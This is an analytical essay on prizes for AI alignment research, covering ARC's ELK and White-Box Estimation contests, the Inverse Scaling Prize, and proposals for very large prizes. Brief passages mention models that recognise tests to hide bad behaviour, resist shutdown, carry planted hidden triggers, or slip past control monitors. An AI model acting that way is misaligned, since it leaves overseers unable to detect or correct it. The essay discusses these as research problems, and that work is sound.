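Entries fell by three-quarters while the money available per entry rose fivefold, so the prizes were probably not too small. The organisers thought the contest lacked prestige, and running it took a lot of their time. One reader noticed that every winner seemed either to work on alignment full time already or to have enough financial support to focus on it. The same reader, who had another job, guessed that a winning entry would have taken about a month. One winner replied that he had worked on his entry in his spare time, for five to ten hours a week. Even so, the prize money seems to have gone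 mostly to people who would have worked on alignment anyway.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, posed a specific problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows. In ARC's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief tampers with the camera so that the screen still shows the diamond. The system has information that the diamond is gone, and its owners want it to report this. They can train it on cases where they know the answer, but a system that reports what a person would believe from looking at the screen would do just as well in that training as one that reports what it knows.

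Entrants proposed training methods, and ARC judged each by looking for a counterexample, a possible case, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a system that gives a wrong answer despite having the information to give the right one. A counterexample meant that the method had not solved the problem, but ARC would still pay for a proposal that got past the counterexamples ARC already knew. This was a sensible way to judge work that nobody could yet test, because one clear counterexample can show that a proposal fails. Failing to find one, however, doesn't show that the proposal works.

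*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that the judges awarded $70,000 after evaluating 30 proposals. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. It had offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal, but none earned that much. The contest did find capable people. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 in the first round, later joined ARC and helped to organise its next big contest. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes the earlier prizes as "more pedagogical" than that contest.

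Later in 2022 the AI Alignment Awards ran two contests, partly to raise awareness of alignment research. One was about systems that learn a goal that fits their training but differs from what their developers intended. The other was about designing a system that would not resist being shut down. The organisers offered up to $100,000, although they expected most awards to be far smaller. Here too, experts had to judge proposals that nobody could test directly.

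The Inverse Scaling Prize of the same year had a more objective test. Entrants submitted sets of questions on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, which might show that ordinary training encourages some kinds of bad behaviour. The organisers offered up to $250,000. From more than 80 entries, they awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each and no first or second prizes. Google researchers then tried the 11 winning sets on models trained with about five times as much computation. Results still got steadily worse with model size on only four sets, and on six they got worse and then recovered.

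An award can also go to work that already exists. The alignment researcher Max Harms has done this for work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The judge doesn't need to write a specification in advance, and nobody spends months on an entry that may earn nothing. But such an award encourages new work only if researchers expect more awards.

### Estimating a network's output without running it

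ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, which opened in 2026, comes much closer to meeting the usual conditions for a prize. Its long-term aim is to find out whether a very capable model would ever undermine human control. Running the model on many inputs may not reveal this, because the model might recognise that it is being tested. Hilton and colleagues hope instead to calculate the answer from the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Methods that look inside a model are called white-box methods.

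The contest uses much simpler networks, with random weights and no training. A network receives a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Each layer multiplies the list by a grid of weights and replaces any negative results with zero:

h(l) = max(W(l) × h(l − 1), 0)

h(l) is the list of numbers after layer l, and W(l) is that layer's grid of weights. Entrants get the weights and have to estimate the average of each number in the final layer over all possible inputs.

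A formula gives the exact average output of a network with one layer. If a neuron multiplies two random inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results, the sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the square root of 3² + 4². Replacing the negative values with zero gives an average of 5/√(2π), or 1.995. Sampling, which means running the neuron on random inputs and averaging the outputs, would take about 85,000 runs to get an answer typically within 0.01. In later layers the sums no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the formulas are only approximate and their errors build up. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that beat sampling on wide networks but broke down as the networks got deeper.

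The score, which entrants try to make as low as possible, is

mean squared error × max(0.1, share of the computing budget used)

Running plain sampling more times doesn't improve the score, because doubling the runs halves the squared error but doubles the compute. An entrant needs a better method to improve the score.

AIcrowd runs the White-Box Estimation Challenge for ARC. Its *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) reports that the reference answers took about 15,000 times as much sampling as an entrant could do within the contest's limits. The organisers can therefore check estimates against answers found by brute-force sampling. To decide the prizes, they re-run each team's chosen entries on new, unseen networks.

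| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Prizes | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Methods that seem to do best | Calculation | Sampling | Calculation |

Of the $150,000, $120,000 goes to the best scores and $30,000 to the best algorithmic contributions, which ARC judges.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. Hilton and colleagues had strongly expected methods without sampling to win. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries and had not named any winners. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and the organisers are due to announce its winners in November.

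The rules allowed entrants to sample, and the score rewarded it. But better sampling does little for ARC's long-term aim, because a capable model might still avoid showing bad behaviour in any of the samples. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, complained that clever sampling is still "running it many times", and built a method that does not sample. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give calculation a better chance. ARC can also use the judged prize to reward qualities the score doesn't measure. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or code that nobody can decipher.

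The change of shape seems to have worked. *Everything we tried*, written by 504aldo in September, describes a one-person entry that was then about tenth on the public leaderboard. The entry started from ARC's example method and lowered the score by a factor of 73. Much of the gain came from tracking how lopsided the distribution of values becomes in each layer, as well as its average and spread. By 504aldo's measurements, calculation beats sampling about 200-fold on the new networks. The leading entries were about twice as good as this one, but their methods were still secret.

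### Gaming and secrecy in the contest

Even with an exact target and a computer as judge, the contest had problems with cheating. Hilton and colleagues had warned that people could hack the program that counts an entry's computation. *predicting a network without running*, an account of Phase 1 by the entrant jamesrahenry, describes a participant who found an operation that the program undercounted. The participant used it to get roughly twice the allowed computation, then reported the fault and declared the resulting score invalid.

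Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard were far more accurate than any published method could explain. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) records that both disappeared in a final rescore. Another entrant, marius_binner, described a submission in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* whose use of computation varied across the 50 public test networks but was identical on all 50 private ones. This suggested that someone had tailored it to the public set. The final re-run on new networks should remove any advantage from such tailoring. For Phase 2, AIcrowd also banned any computation that its counting program could not detect.

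ARC also wanted to learn how the best methods worked, but a prize for the best score gives entrants a reason to keep their methods secret. One entrant reviewed 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that had beaten their own, nearly all without an explanation of how they worked. *A technique census of Phase 1* argues that prizes for contributions, unlike prizes for scores, reward entrants for publishing.

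The contribution prize brought some methods into the open. About 20 participants published their findings, and one late entrant cut the lowest published error by 29% by combining parts that other teams had described. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, winners must release their code under an open-source licence or forfeit the prize. But publishing first during the contest has drawbacks. After 504aldo released a full method, another entrant counted 13 exact copies of it under other people's names.

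Language models did much of the work in ARC's contest. Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code, and jamesrahenry found that nearly every late write-up disclosed that AI agents had largely run the experiments. This makes a contest easier to enter, but it also weakens the case for holding one, because ARC could run the same agents itself, as Anthropic did with faults in small models. The contest still gave ARC about 300 entrants in Phase 1, who chose different directions and paid their own costs. If a problem can be scored automatically, a sponsor should probably run AI agents on it for a few weeks before holding a contest, to see what they leave unsolved.

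### Sorting the problems

The table sorts alignment problems by what a prize needs. "Results shared" means that other researchers would learn how the winner did it.

| Problem | Goal specified? | Success verified? | Entry affordable? | Results shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or numerical subproblems | Yes | Yes, often by computer | Usually | If the rules require it |
| Finding a planted flaw in a model | Yes | Yes, because the organiser knows the answer | Yes, for small open models | If winners must explain their method |
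| Benchmarks | Yes, but only as a score | The score is easy to check, its meaning is not | Depends on the computing needed | If the rules require it |
| Conceptual proposals | Roughly | Only by expert opinion | Yes in money, less so in time | Yes, since the entry is the explanation |
| "Solving alignment" as a whole | No | Not reliably before people depend on it | Only for well-funded teams | Doubtful, especially for AI companies |

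Formal problems include mathematical proofs, which a computer can check if the entrant writes them in a suitable language. An expert still has to confirm that the theorem captures the safety property the sponsor cares about, but can do this once, before the contest opens.

The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model they had altered. They could check answers immediately because they had planted the trigger themselves. Oscar Delaney's essay *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) gives this as an example of a prize-suited problem in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A method that finds planted triggers may still miss flaws that arise naturally in training, so the sponsor should vary how it plants triggers and keep some kinds back for the final test.

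OscarD also suggests a benchmark for controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Entrants would have to use a weak model to build a monitor that, within a fixed computing budget, catches a minimum share of the harmful actions of a stronger model trained to misbehave. The score would be clear, but the stronger model would misbehave in ways its trainers had chosen. The sponsor could make the benchmark more convincing by paying another group of entrants to train models that get past the monitors.

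OscarD considers hardware the most promising field for prizes because sponsors can describe in detail what they want. One example is a device that limits a data centre to running AI models rather than training them. Such a device would help governments verify an agreement on AI, but it would not align a model.

Judging by past contests, conceptual proposals suit small prizes that help to find promising researchers. ARC received 197 proposals on eliciting latent knowledge and paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal, counting those that won nothing. That is cheap if even a few of the entrants later become good researchers, but ARC's staff also had to read every proposal.

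### A prize of up to $1 billion

In 2022 Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours assessing the idea of a heavily advertised contest that would pay tens of millions of dollars, or even $1 billion, for answers to hard open questions in alignment. It mildly favoured the idea, but only if someone ran the contest especially well.

Rethink Priorities measured the benefit mainly in hours of research. The Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems worth $1 million each, had attracted perhaps 7 million hours of work in about 20 years. Rethink Priorities guessed that an alignment prize might attract a fortieth as much, or 175,000 hours, which is about 6% of its estimate of the time people had already spent on AI safety. At $1 billion, the sponsor would pay about $5,700 an hour. If the prize attracted ten times as much work, the cost would fall to $570 an hour. A $100 million prize might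 attract nearly as many people, at a far lower cost per hour.

These figures are, by the study's own account, guesses based on other guesses, but they help compare a prize with salaries. The 175,000 hours are about 88 years of full-time work, or $26 million at $300,000 per researcher per year. A sponsor pays a $1 billion prize only if somebody wins, so it can expect to pay less than it would in salaries if it thinks the chance of a win is below 2.6%. But it would then also have little hope of a solution. A prize this large therefore makes sense mainly if it would attract people whom the sponsor could not have found and hired.

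OscarD gives further reasons that apply to AI donors in particular. If their investments are growing quickly, they gain by paying later, and more advanced AI systems might by then be able to help with the judging. Some researchers who would not want a grant from an AI company's employees might also accept a prize from an independent panel.

The biggest obstacle is that nobody has a question that merits a billion-dollar prize. A now-closed fund suggested prizes for reverse-engineering an entire image-recognition network and for making such networks almost impossible to fool while preserving their accuracy. Both goals are fairly clear, but achieving them would not align an AI system. Rethink Priorities proposed that a prize question should have near-unanimous support from alignment researchers, appeal to the outsiders it is meant to attract, and hold up to a sceptic's criticism. These are good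 criteria, but near-unanimity may be impossible in a field that disagrees about which approaches could work at all. Four years later, OscarD was still pessimistic about writing a detailed specification for even a narrow part of the problem.

### Panels, milestones and later payment

Without a well-defined question, a sponsor can let experts decide who wins. OscarD describes a grand prize, perhaps of several billion dollars, that the sponsor would pay only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that someone had solved alignment. But larger prizes attract more bad entries. If a team could prepare a persuasive but mistaken proposal for $1 million, entering it for a $1 billion prize would be worthwhile with more than a 0.1% chance of convincing the panel. With a $10 million prize, the team would need more than a 10% chance.

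A panel may also put off good entrants. Rethink Priorities doubted that outsiders would commit resources to a contest judged by whether five alignment researchers liked the result. The sponsor could open up the judging by publishing each serious entry and paying anyone who finds a fatal flaw in it. This would extend ARC's search for counterexamples to people outside the panel, but it still could not prove that an entry works.

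Milestone prizes are a better answer to secrecy. OscarD recommends paying for partial results, and even for promising failures, as long as the teams share what they found. ARC Prize, a separate organisation that runs contests for general AI abilities, has tried something similar. Partway through one contest, it awarded $37,500 to the best open-source solutions so far (ARC Prize, 2026). Researchers also seem willing to explain their methods when doing so can win a prize. ARC Prize gives prizes for papers, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it received 90, up from 47 the year before.

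ARC Prize also offers evidence that a prize can speed up AI capabilities, which is another objection to using prizes for alignment. After its 2024 contest, ARC Prize (2024) knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on its benchmark. The organisers wanted this, since they aimed to advance AI. An alignment prize could have the same effect by accident if its problem also has commercial uses, or if mathematicians who come for the prize move on to building more capable models. Rethink Priorities raised this risk and was not sure how to reduce it. A sponsor can at least favour problems with few other uses, such as finding hidden triggers, over general ones, such as making models more reliable.

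Sponsors could also wait and pay for whatever turns out to have helped. They wouldn't have to specify the winning result in advance, and they would avoid much of the gaming because judges could see how a method performed in use. But entrants would have to wait for years without knowing what the judges will value. If a team discounts future money by 10% a year, $1 million in ten years is worth about $386,000 to it now. Paying afterwards also doesn't help developers decide which method to trust before they deploy a dangerous system, and if the method then fails, withholding the prize won't undo the harm.

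Smaller, more frequent prizes avoid some of these difficulties. A researcher consulted by Rethink Priorities preferred several $10 million contests to one of $100 million, because theorists, programmers and philosophers would be interested in different problems. In a comment on OscarD's essay, someone with experience of prizes argued that the size of the prize matters less than people assume, and that organisers do better by seeking out possible entrants and giving them quick feedback. The AI Alignment Prize fits this view, since the money per entry kept rising while the number of entrants dwindled.

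### Is the measurable problem close enough?

ARC's contest measures how well people can estimate the average output of a random network. It is motivated by the question of whether a trained AI system would ever do something terrible in unusual circumstances, but even a perfect solution to the contest problem might not help answer that question.

Averages are a poor guide to rare events. The 504aldo method has a typical error (root mean squared error) of about 0.00015. If an output were 1 when a system did something catastrophic and 0 otherwise, an estimate of the average output with that error could not distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails on one input in 10,000. A useful safety test would have to estimate the chance of rare events directly, which is a different calculation but might use some of the same mathematics.

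Trained networks are also very different from random ones, and several entrants said they would rather work on trained ones. ARC's researchers reply that a trained network still has all the disorder of a random one, with extra structure on top, so methods that can't handle random networks are not ready for trained ones. They hope to adapt the methods to each step of training. This is plausible, but as they acknowledge, it is a bet, because the structure that training adds could be the hard part.

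The contest has already shown that results depend heavily on the choice of test. Calculation did best on networks with 8 layers, sampling on those with 32, and calculation again on wider networks with 16. jamesrahenry found that calculation stays ahead of sampling up to about 24 layers when each layer has 64 numbers, and beyond 48 layers when each has 1,024. Large language models have far wider layers than that, which is mildly encouraging for ARC, but they also have a different design and are not random. A sponsor who had tested only the Phase 1 shape might have concluded that white-box methods were not worth pursuing.

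A subproblem can be worth a prize even if it turns out to be a dead end. ARC's researchers say they want to find out soon if no good method exists for random networks, so they can give up the project. One team of entrants provided some evidence by replacing parts of the standard calculation with their true values. The team found that even a perfect version, which tracks the average and spread of each layer exactly, would have come only about fifth in Phase 1. ARC can now rule out spending years refining that calculation for networks of the shape tested. The purse is about a quarter of an average grant from the Alignment Project, so the contest does not need a high chance of leading to a safety method to justify its cost to ARC. The entrants' time is worth more than the purse, and they might have spent some of it on problems closer to the real one.

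A sponsor could test whether progress on the measurable problem carries over to the one it cares about by keeping back part of the money for whoever first gets a winning method to work on trained networks. ARC has been wary of holding such a contest, because entrants could use a lot of computation beforehand to train a program that predicts the answers without explaining them. Running the final tests on networks trained for tasks that entrants had not seen would make this harder.
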